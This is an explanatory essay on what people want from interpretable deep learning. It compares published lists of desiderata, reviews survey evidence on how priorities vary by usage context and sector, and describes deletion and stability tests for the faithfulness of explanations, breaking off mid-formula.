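# Desiderata for interpretable deep learning and how to rank them by application domain

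## What people want from interpretable deep learning

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Engineers supply examples rather than writing the network's rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs match the examples closely enough. For instance, a network trained on labelled photographs of skin can sort new photographs into benign and malignant, but nobody can read its parameters and see why it classified a particular photograph as malignant.

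Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. People usually want it as a means to something else. A hospital may want to know whether a skin classifier will still work with a different camera, and a regulator may want to know whether it makes more mistakes on dark skin. Researchers call such wanted properties desiderata (singular: desideratum). *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021) uses the word for stakeholders' interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands regarding a system. Several groups have published lists of desiderata that overlap a good deal but also use the same words for different things, so anyone ranking the properties first has to work out what each word refers to.

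### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

A transparent model is simple or structured enough for a person to understand directly. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) gives the example of a falling rule list, a series of if-then rules that the user applies in order. The estimated risk drops from each rule to the next. One such list estimates the risk that a breast mass is malignant.

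Simple types of model are not always transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The readable parts of a model can also mislead. In one of Lipton's examples, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

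A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. A doctor might see, next to the diagnosis, the earlier tumours that the network treats as most similar to this one. Two types come up constantly:

- An attribution gives each input a share of the output. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, illustrate it with a network that classifies the phrase "not very good" as negative. Their method scores groups of words as well as single words, so "very good" gets a strongly positive score and the full phrase, once "not" joins it, a negative one.
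- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A person whose loan application failed might learn that the model would have approved the same application with a somewhat lower debt ratio.

Post-hoc methods let an organisation keep an accurate but opaque model, though the explanations they produce may be wrong. Lipton warns that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

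Even standards bodies have not settled the vocabulary. In a March 2025 draft of a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC (2025) concede that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". They define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system to the people concerned, whereas Lipton uses the term to mean understanding the mechanism. A company could meet the ISO/IEC definition by documenting a network well, even if nobody understands how the network works. ISO/IEC published the finished specification in September 2025.

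### Lipton's five desiderata

Lipton reviewed the reasons given in the literature for wanting interpretability. The usual scores for a model need only its predictions and the correct answers, so someone who has those scores and still asks for an interpretation must want something the scores leave out. Lipton concludes that the demand arises from a mismatch between a model's performance on a test set and the real consequences of using it. Hiring software, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to express the last two as a number for a training procedure to optimise.

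Trust is the vaguest of the five desiderata. If it means confidence that the model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. It may also mean feeling at ease with the model. Lipton's more useful version is about whether to hand control to the model, which depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. If the model errs only where people also err, there is no expected loss from handing over control. If it fails on cases that people find easy, there may always be a reason to keep a person supervising it.

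People hope to learn about causality from interpretable models. Supervised models learn associations, and an unobserved factor may cause both associated variables. An interpretation can still suggest a hypothesis to test by experiment, as a regression might suggest that smoking causes lung cancer.

Transferability means that a model keeps working under conditions that differ from its training data. The standard example, which Lipton takes from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

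Informativeness matters when a model advises a person who then makes the decision. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the answer may be right, but the student cannot combine it with what she already knows.

The last desideratum is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use predictions of reoffending when deciding whom to detain, and an accuracy figure does not show whether those predictions discriminate by race. Lipton adds that people should be able to contest a decision, a requirement most other lists lack. To do so, they need reasons specific enough to be shown false.

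### The incompleteness argument

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and treat it as a means of checking other properties. Their list has seven:

- fairness: the system does not discriminate against protected groups;
- privacy: the method protects sensitive information in the data;
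- reliability and robustness, which they define together: performance stays at a certain level when parameters or inputs vary;
- causality: a change in output that the model predicts would also occur in the real system;
- usability: the system gives people information that helps them with a task;
- trust: the system has the confidence of its human users.

They argue that many systems need no explanation. Software that sorts letters by postal code, for example, needs none, either because its errors have no serious consequences or because long study and use have validated it. An explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something people care about, which the system doesn't optimise and its evaluators don't measure.

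They describe five situations of this kind. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot define it as an objective. A safety engineer cannot list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants a fair classifier, but fairness is too abstract to encode fully, or nobody anticipated the bias. A designer optimises a proxy, as when a clinical system aims to control cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. Finally, two precisely defined goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, may conflict in a way that nobody fully understands.

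Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and reason formally with the result. In statistical terms, a small data set or a poor sensor produces variance of a known size, whereas an incomplete problem produces a bias of unknown size. Data on more patients would narrow the error bars around the cholesterol system's predictions, but its recommendations would still not account for adherence, because adherence is not in the objective. No error bar would reveal this omission, though a doctor who reads why the system recommends a demanding drug regime might notice it.

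This argument implies that people need interpretability less as they get better at stating what they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim make this point about fairness and privacy, where researchers wrote formal definitions and made rigorous progress "without the need for interpretability". Interpretability is still needed for the goals that nobody has managed to write down. Even there, they claim only that an explanation can help people check qualitatively whether the other properties hold, which falls short of establishing that they do. For instance, an explanation that fails to match any plausible causal structure raises a concern.

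### A longer list and a shorter one

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications and identified nine goals: trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. Accessibility means that non-experts can help improve a model, and interactivity means that users can adjust it. They also paired each goal with an audience. For example, they paired fairness with regulators and the people affected by decisions, and informativeness with everyone.

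Informativeness is by far the most common goal in the reviewed publications, followed by transferability. Several authors call trustworthiness the primary aim of explainable AI, yet the review lists only nine works under it, seven under causality and one under privacy awareness. These counts show how researchers justify their papers and are poor evidence of what a hospital or a water company needs.

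Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, offer only three criteria, because they ask how to choose an interpretation method for a given problem and audience. The first, predictive accuracy, is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. The second, descriptive accuracy, is how well the interpretation method captures what the model learned. The third, relevancy, requires that the interpretation give a particular audience insight into the chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same genomic model.

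Predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict. A simple model is easy to describe correctly but may predict worse on complex data such as images, while a deep network tends to predict well but be hard to describe. Murdoch and colleagues use relevancy to decide which accuracy matters more. In a fairness audit, descriptive accuracy can matter more. However, Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that the conflict may not exist on many data sets.

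In *Interpretable Deep Learning*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) use "trustworthiness" to describe the method that produces explanations. They call a method trustworthy if it properly reveals the model's rationale, even when the model itself is bad.

| Property | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Murdoch and colleagues | Where a word has two meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
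| Trust | Trust | Trust | Trustworthiness | Not listed | For Li and colleagues, "trustworthiness" is faithfulness of the explanation method |
| Reliability | Split between trust and transferability | Reliability, robustness | Confidence | Part of predictive accuracy | "Confidence" is either a model's steadiness or a user's state of mind |
| Causality | Causality | Causality | Causality | Left to causal inference, a separate field | In the ISO/IEC draft, a "cause" is what can lead a system to its decision, not a cause in the world |
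| Transferability | Transferability | Closest: robustness | Transferability | Not listed | Can also mean that people reuse a model's knowledge on another problem |
| Informativeness | Informativeness | Usability | Informativeness, accessibility, interactivity | Relevancy | Information about the task, or about the model's inner relations |
| Fairness | Fair and ethical decisions | Fairness | Fairness | A use of interpretation, not a criterion | Absence of discrimination, or also the chance to contest a decision |
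| Privacy | Not listed | Privacy | Privacy awareness | Not listed | Protection of the training data, or the use of explanations to assess it |
| Faithfulness | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Descriptive accuracy | Other authors write "fidelity" or "trustworthiness" |
| Stability | Not listed | Not listed | Under confidence | A precondition for interpretation | "Robustness" can refer to the model or to its explanation |

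All three lists of motives for interpretability include causality, fairness and trust, but none includes faithfulness, even though every use of a post-hoc explanation depends on it.

### Properties of the system and properties of the explanation

That gap exists because the lists mix properties of the system with properties of the explanation. Reliability, transferability, fairness and privacy belong to the system, and they hold or fail whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. Causality mostly belongs to the system too, since the test is whether an intervention would produce the predicted change, although people also base causal claims on explanations. The properties of the explanation are faithfulness (how accurately it describes what the model does), stability (how little it changes between similar inputs) and comprehensibility (how easily its audience can follow it).

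Li and colleagues similarly class fairness, transferability and privacy as standards that constrain the model, and informativeness and plausibility as matters of whether people understand the interpretation. Reviews of explanation quality cover only the interpretation, not the standards for the model. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted measures from 362 publications under seven headings: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. None of Lipton's five desiderata is among them. The review calls stability "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of a model.

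A model can have every system property without being interpretable, because those properties concern behaviour. An engineer can measure a network's reliability by feeding it noisy inputs and counting errors, and a mathematician can prove a privacy guarantee about its training procedure, without knowing how the network reaches its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim name aircraft collision avoidance both as a system that people trust and as one that needs no explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that a trustworthy or transferable model need not be explainable.

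A model can also be interpretable without having the other properties people want. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Lipton notes that borrowers can still raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't improve their ability to repay. According to Marcinkevičs and Vogt, Caruana's group used additive models for pneumonia, which sum a separate curve for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs, so people could read off the effect of each. This let the researchers see the problem with asthma and correct it, but it did not make the model safe to transfer.

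Langer and colleagues distinguish two facets of a desideratum. The substantial facet is whether the system has the property, and the epistemic facet is whether a person can know or assess that it does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of the subject for the construction industry, applies this distinction to a manager who uses AI to assess safety risks. The software may be accurate and reliable, yet the manager may have no way to tell. Interpretability mainly serves the epistemic facet. Test results and certificates also serve it, and an explanation may be unnecessary where they suffice.

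An explanation can serve that purpose only if it is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how an unfaithful explanation can lead a clinician to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons, or a developer to try to repair a fault that does not exist. American lenders also need faithful explanations, because the law requires them to state the real principal reasons when they refuse credit. It is not possible to tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Dembinsky and colleagues show this with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that counted most. An odd-looking map may mean that the model is flawed or that the map is unfaithful. They also cite evidence that people accept predictions more readily when an explanation comes with them, often without examining it.

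Faithfulness is itself incompletely defined. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices the general idea leaves open, such as which changes to the input should count as a test, and argue that these choices must be justified for each setting. Karimi (2026), by contrast, argues in *Position* that the causal model governing the system provides a correct answer, and that explanations conflict because researchers have not recovered it. If that is right, causality is the foundation for the other desiderata rather than one of them. The desiderata would still need ranking, because someone with a complete causal model of a lending system would have to decide whether to use it to investigate discrimination, predict next year's defaults or explain one applicant's refusal.

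### Papers that leave the required properties unstated

Lipton complained that authors claimed interpretability without saying what they meant. A decade later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint with numbers in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in July. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% gave any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The error rate is about as large as the 11% figures, so those are rough, but it could hardly reverse the contrast with 77%.

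In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, about 59% had wanted explanations to understand patterns in data, the same share to increase trust, and 53% to debug a model. Yet 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small. It also probably leans towards people who like these tools, which makes the 44% more striking.

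The specific criticism is that researchers discuss properties such as faithfulness or robustness without stating which aspect of the model's behaviour the property should capture or why the task needs it. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map is faithful but doesn't help, because it contains nothing about risk factors or what to do next. A counterfactual can fail in the same way. It may be correct that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved if they were younger, but the applicant can't act on that.

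They consider the objection that theory can wait, since deep learning itself advanced by trial and error long before anyone could explain why it worked. They reply that deep learning had benchmark scores as a clear signal of progress, which explainability lacks. This seems right as far as it goes, because a benchmark for explanations requires first deciding which property to score. They propose choosing properties by purpose, for example robustness for a regulator's audit and computational speed for interactive debugging. They offer these pairings as illustrations, without evidence that auditors or developers would rank the properties that way.

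## Whether priorities follow the sector or the task

A single ranking of these properties for each sector, such as hospitals or banks, may not suit everyone in it, because people in the same sector want explanations for different purposes, called usage contexts. In a hospital, doctors choose treatments, engineers debug software and auditors look for discrimination. The best direct comparison, a survey from 2022, found that experts' priorities changed with the usage context and detected no effect of the application. The finding about usage contexts is fairly solid, but the one about applications is less certain because the survey had about seven people per application. Other evidence suggests that the sector matters too, chiefly for properties that the survey left out.

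### Stating who needs the explanation, and for what

"The system must be explainable" is too vague to help rank desiderata. In 2019 Köhl and colleagues tried to define such requirements more exactly. Their template, reproduced in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), has blanks for the system, the target group, the context and the aspect that needs explaining. A bank might use it to require that its fraud detector be explainable to analysts, while they review blocked payments, with respect to why it blocked a particular payment. An auditor who inspects the same detector once a year would fill in the blanks differently.

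*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so she can brake. An investigator needs a detailed record of every part of the decision, and has weeks to read it. Each would find the other's explanation useless, even though the car, the sector and the error are the same.

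Job titles are only a rough guide to these needs. IEEE P7001, a standard on transparency, distinguishes end users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and a combined group of lawyers and expert witnesses. But *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which such groups were not always clearly distinct. A developer may debug a model one day and check it for bias the next.

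Doshi-Velez and Kim propose four factors that might make two tasks alike in the explanations they need:

- **Global or local.** A scientist studying how galaxies form wants the general patterns in a model, and so does someone looking for bias. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for one decision.
- **Type and severity of incompleteness.** The missing part of the problem may be an input, a constraint, a cost or something inside the model. It may also be large or small. Checking whether a self-driving car leaves the road in a fixed list of scenarios is a nearly complete problem, whereas "safe urban driving" is much less so.
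- **Time.** A nurse at the bedside or an operator running a plant has to understand the explanation quickly. A scientist may have days.
- **Expertise.** Specialists may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

By these factors, software that helps prevent medical errors at the bedside may resemble software that helps moderators find abusive posts, because both support a quick decision about a single case. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer the factors as hypotheses and suggest testing them with a large table of each explanation method's measured performance on each real task. Statisticians could then use the table to work out which tasks belong together. Filling it would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment.

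### When nobody needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people can do without an explanation when errors have no serious consequences or when long study and use have validated the system. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

Aircraft collision avoidance can do without explanations only if the system has been thoroughly tested, because a failure could kill everyone on board. High stakes therefore create a need for explanations only when testing leaves out something that matters. An ad server's errors are harmless only if nobody minds who sees which advertisement, which is doubtful for jobs or housing.

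The second case is also limited, because a record of safe operation counts only for routine use in conditions like those in which the system has already run. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guide to safety-critical systems, lists accident investigation as a separate occasion for explanations. Pilots may never need to know how a collision-avoidance system reaches its output, but an investigator will need to know after a crash. The exemption therefore applies to a task, and the same system may lose it when the task changes.

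Beaudouin and colleagues add an economic test. They identify seven kinds of cost and argue that an explanation is socially useful only if its total benefits exceed these costs. Under this test, a person's desire for an explanation may not be enough to justify the expense of providing it.

### How experts' priorities change with the usage context

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, 32 of them researchers. They randomly assigned each expert to one of five applications: personal investment, loan applications, hiring, medical diagnosis, or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The expert then considered that application in up to six usage contexts:

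- model improvement, such as debugging;
- capability assessment, when someone new to the system wants to know what it can and cannot do;
- decision support;
- adapting control, when users adjust how the system behaves or uses their data;
- domain learning, when people use the model to learn about its subject;
- model auditing, for instance for compliance with the law.

For each context, the expert rated twelve properties of an explanation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). These are the mean ratings:

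| Property of the explanation | Improve model | Assess capability | Support decision | Adapt control | Learn domain | Audit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: true to how the AI works | 4.61 | 4.09 | 4.14 | 4.26 | 4.20 | 4.54 | 4.30 |
| Translucence: open about its own limits | 4.06 | 4.40 | 4.11 | 4.29 | 4.23 | 4.43 | 4.25 |
| Uncertainty: shows how sure the AI is | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.31 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
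| Stability: consistent for similar cases | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.83 | 4.01 |
| Interactivity: answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.31 | 3.86 | 3.89 | 3.92 |
| Comprehensibility: easy to understand | 3.94 | 4.20 | 3.97 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| Completeness: covers all that the AI uses | 3.67 | 3.23 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.37 | 3.70 |
| Actionability: helps decide what to do next | 3.48 | 3.69 | 3.91 | 3.86 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 3.55 |
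| Compactness: only what is necessary | 3.42 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.60 | 3.03 | 3.45 |
| Coherence: fits what the user knows | 3.18 | 3.54 | 3.17 | 3.46 | 3.03 | 2.97 | 3.23 |
| Personalisation: tailored to the user | 2.67 | 3.63 | 3.43 | 2.94 | 3.57 | 2.57 | 3.14 |
| Novelty: tells the user something new | 2.88 | 2.51 | 3.20 | 2.91 | 3.17 | 2.37 | 2.82 |

The experts' relative ratings of the properties varied significantly with the usage context (p = 0.038). Completeness varied most, from 4.37 for auditing to 3.11 for decision support, where it ranked last. One expert explained that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, whereas someone deciding about a single case mainly needs to know how certain the prediction is. Stability was rated highest for model improvement, at 4.27. An engineer tracing a fault would struggle if the explanation changed between nearly identical inputs.

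The four top-ranked properties (faithfulness, translucence, uncertainty and stability) each varied by about half a point or less across the six contexts, while completeness, personalisation, interactivity and compactness varied by roughly a point or more. The context therefore mostly changes the order of the properties below the top four. The order within the top four is uncertain, though, because the gap between faithfulness and translucence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

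Liao and colleagues also surveyed 32 end users with financial assets, recruited online. These participants practised telling the twelve properties apart, then rated them for the investment application in every context except model improvement. Shifts in their priorities between contexts did not differ significantly from the experts' (p = 0.529), but the two groups valued some properties differently overall. For adapting control, end users rated personalisation 4.09 and experts rated it 2.94. For decision support, experts rated interactivity highest, at 4.29, while end users rated it 3.81. The researchers suggest that end users may want a system to offer the right explanation without being asked, whereas experts imagine a dialogue.

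Experts using a rating scale don't have to choose between desiderata. They can rate both completeness and compactness as very important, even though lengthening an explanation to make it more complete also makes it less compact. Liao and colleagues suggest using the mean ratings as weights when comparing explanation methods, but they advise caution with the exact numbers.

### Why the survey cannot rule out differences between sectors

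The survey found no significant effect of the application on average ratings (p = 0.371). This result concerns whether experts who considered loans, for example, gave higher ratings overall than experts who considered medicine. A difference in how they ranked the properties would appear as an interaction between application and property. Liao and colleagues report that no interaction with the application was significant either, but they give no figures.

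The design was much better at detecting effects of context than effects of application. Each expert rated nearly every context but only one application, so comparisons between contexts draw on all 35 people, while comparisons between applications are between groups of about seven. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two groups of seven has a standard error of about 0.53. For a single property in a single context, two applications would then have to differ by more than a point to stand out from chance. Only the ratings for completeness and personalisation changed that much between contexts. Pooling the contexts helps somewhat, but the study could still have missed a sector effect as large as most of the context effects.

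The choice of applications also made a sector effect less likely. All five involve decisions about individual people, and none involves infrastructure. The researchers chose high-stakes applications, which removed much of the variation in how serious errors are, one of the main ways sectors differ. The experts specialized in explanation rather than in lending or medicine, and 18 of the 35 were only somewhat or slightly confident about the application they had to consider. People who don't know a sector well are likely to rely on general principles.

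Finally, all twelve properties describe the explanation. The ratings did not cover causality, transferability, fairness, privacy or the reliability of the model, so a water company could not use them to decide whether transferability should outrank causality.

### What differs between sectors

Sectors differ most clearly in their legal rules. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), American credit guidance specifies what lenders must include in a rejection notice, British health service guidance sets standards for informing patients, and American employment guidance covers disclosures about discrimination. Such rules can make a property compulsory regardless of how a survey ranks it, and they also affect how to define it. For credit notices, Shanklin and colleagues base the choice of a faithfulness measure on the notice's form and purpose and on what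 institutions require, so two sectors that both rank faithfulness first could still need different tests for it.

Errors differ in how much harm they do and how easily people can correct them. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank's fraud detector with a precision of 0.71, which means 29% of the payments it flags are legitimate. An unnecessary operation cannot be undone, unlike a blocked payment, which the customer can dispute.

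People also differ in how far they can act on an explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that someone refused credit may be able to change their financial behaviour, while a patient may be biologically unable to change what led to a prediction. Actionability therefore deserves less weight in some medical uses, even when the person asking is, like the loan applicant, the subject of the prediction.

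Models also go out of date for different reasons in different sectors, which directly affects transferability. The same paper attributes distribution shift in credit to economic cycles, in health care to new treatments and changes in the population's health, and in employment to the labour market. In some fields, people also try to defeat the model. *Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey of explainable language processing, notes that attributions from a detector of AI-written text show which words led it to flag the text, so a writer can use them to evade it. This gives moderators, unlike doctors, a reason to limit explanations.

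There is some evidence that the application changes what people want even when their role stays the same. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave 698 American adults one of six scenarios about a decision that affected someone personally: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, good or bad medical news, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. Participants ranked six styles of explanation. Overall they preferred a complete account of the causes. For the refused loan, however, they preferred a counterfactual explanation and a comparison with someone who got the loan. For the late arrival, they ranked a comparison with the user's normal journey about as highly as the complete account.

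This is a better test of the application's effect than the one by Liao and colleagues, because it held the role constant and had about 116 people per scenario. Participants' existing knowledge may partly explain the result. Many in the loan scenario were sure that income or employment was the factor that mattered, while those in the medical scenarios seldom singled one out. But the scenarios also differed in stakes and urgency, and each style appeared in only one wording per scenario, so some of the preference could be due to a particularly good sentence. The survey dates from 2022 and measured what people liked, not necessarily what they understood.

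These findings suggest that the sector mainly determines legal minimums and the importance of system properties such as transferability, while the usage context mainly determines which properties of the explanation matter. Nobody has tested this division directly, and the loan result shows that it isn't strict.

### Attempts to match applications to explanations

Comparisons between sectors easily turn into comparisons between roles. *Explainability in Practice* contrasts clinicians, who need explanations in medical concepts, with financial regulators, who demand audit trails. But a hospital regulator might also want an audit trail, and a loan officer might want explanations in lending concepts. The survey reports that systematic comparison across domains is lacking.

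Two recent studies found similar results in different applications, but neither establishes whether priorities follow the sector or the task. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) identified 153 explanation needs in two software products, Microsoft Teams and Envilio. Needs about the system's behaviour made up 42% of the total for Teams and 45% for Envilio, and in both they outnumbered needs about how to interact with the software. However, these are categories of question, so they provide little evidence about whether an answer should be stable or complete.

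Mestre and colleagues scored five explanation methods for the fraud detector and reached the same recommendation as in their earlier work on predicting which employees will leave. They take this as early evidence that the recommendation generalises, but the agreement was close to guaranteed because they reused the same formulas and largely the same scores, which they had assigned themselves.

Mestre and colleagues recommend three kinds of explanation for a single bank's model, depending on the task. Rule extraction, which approximates the model with if-then rules, scored 3.90 out of 5. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scored 3.82, and counterfactual explanations scored 3.80. Because the scores were so close, they chose by speed. The bank has 200 milliseconds to process a payment, and rule extraction takes longer. They therefore recommend SHAP for every payment, counterfactual explanations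 for disputes and analysts' reviews, and a weekly set of rules for compliance audits.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, offer a more general scheme. They classify explanations in three ways:

- **Source:** the explanation comes either from the process that made the decision or from a separate account of it afterwards.
- **Depth:** it covers either how the model used its inputs or also how training produced the model.
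- **Scope:** it either justifies particular decisions or teaches people how the model behaves in general.

A deeper explanation matters when someone has to prevent an error from happening again. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a heat map shows which part of the image led to the error. An account of the training data may also suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

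Sheh and Monteath think a household robot that has surprised its owner can give a plausible explanation made up afterwards, which may even be better than the true one if the owner accepts it more readily. For investigations and compliance, they require an explanation drawn from the actual decision process, including how training shaped the model. They call these categories "applications", but the second covers both self-driving cars and privacy law, so they are sorting by task.

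The scheme comes without supporting data, and the advice about the robot is questionable. The experts in the 2022 survey never rated faithfulness below 4.09 on average, even for newcomers assessing a system. An owner who accepts a false account may also rely on the robot in a situation where the account fails.

Sheh and Monteath's scheme doesn't provide a fixed table for choosing methods. A decision tree can in principle supply every combination of source, depth and scope, but approximating a diagonal boundary can take so many rules that they consider the tree no more informative to a person than a network's weights. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) conclude that no general mapping connects needs to methods. One feature of a method may serve several needs, and one need may depend on several seemingly unrelated features. They recommend recording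 the stakeholder's needs separately from the method's features and matching the two again for each use.

### Preferences and measured benefit

All the rankings above rest on opinions or on scores that researchers assigned. Experiments that measure performance complicate them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, including wrong ones, and did not improve their performance significantly more than showing how confident the AI was. This fits the high rating that experts gave to uncertainty, but it also means that people can welcome an explanation that does not help them.

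Newer evidence is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but the analysis was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. People working with AI also did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Explanations may help by persuading people to follow a system that is usually better than they are, which would not help them spot its mistakes.

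The benefit also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI helped people classify text. When the task was to detect deceptive writing, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations helped little, because they contained hardly any relevant information that people didn't already have. The paper suggests running a pilot in which people do the task without explanations, then choosing the explanations that supply the information those people lack.

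## How to test the reliability of a model and of its explanations

A model and its explanations need separate tests, because a network may detect faults accurately while the explanation beside each alarm is wrong. There are three questions to answer:

| Question | Measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model perform reliably? | Accuracy on unseen cases, with and without realistic noise | Why the model gives its answers |
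| Is the explanation faithful? | Change in the output when a tester removes the inputs that supposedly mattered | Whether the model is right |
| Is the explanation stable? | Largest change in the explanation, divided by the change in the input | Whether the explanation is true of the model |

### Testing the model

The basic measure of a model's reliability is its accuracy on cases that were not used to train it. To cover noise as well, a tester alters each case in ways that could happen in use, for example by adding a sensor's known measurement error. Robust accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right in both the original and every altered version. If a model classifies 95 of 100 clean records correctly but gets 15 of those wrong under at least one alteration, its robust accuracy is 80%.

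Test scores can make a model look more reliable than it is. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that test data can influence a model's design even if the model isn't trained on it, for instance when engineers choose a type of network because it did well on the same benchmark. More test data also won't reveal a systematic error, such as one caused by a distorted instrument that recorded both the training and the test data.

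A network's confidence score is a poor substitute for testing. Classifiers usually use a function called softmax to convert their final scores into numbers that look like probabilities. According to Scorzato, these numbers become more inflated the less an input resembles the training data. Networks have misclassified slightly altered images with more than 99% confidence.

### Testing faithfulness by deletion

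In a deletion test, the tester removes the inputs with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls. Removing an input means replacing it with a neutral value, such as zero or the average, known as the baseline. If f(x) is the output for input x, and x₋ₖ is the same input without its k highest-ranked parts, the drop is:

Dₖ = f(x) − f(x₋ₖ)

The tester calculates the drop for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then does the same while removing inputs in random order. A faithful ranking should produce clearly larger drops than the random order, especially when k is small.

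This version uses only the order of the attributions. To test their sizes too, the tester can compare the drop that the attributions predict with the actual drop. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the two over many alterations. Lower is better, and zero means that every predicted drop matched the actual one.

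Deletion tests can mislead because they produce strange inputs. A photograph with grey squares in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because of the squares themselves, whatever they cover. One remedy, called remove and retrain, is to delete the top-ranked inputs from every training example, train a fresh model, and check whether it loses more accuracy than a model trained after random deletions. This takes a lot of compute because each fraction of inputs deleted requires new training. Deletion tests can also mislead when inputs are redundant. If two sensors carry the same information, removing one may change nothing, even though the model uses both.

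The tester can also first run a quick check by replacing the network's trained parameters with random numbers and generating the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. A reliable explanation method must pass this check, but passing is far from enough to show that the method is reliable. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a way of making heat maps, fails the check.

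### Testing stability

Local stability concerns small changes around one input. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and x′ is a nearby input, the measure is:

S(x) = the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

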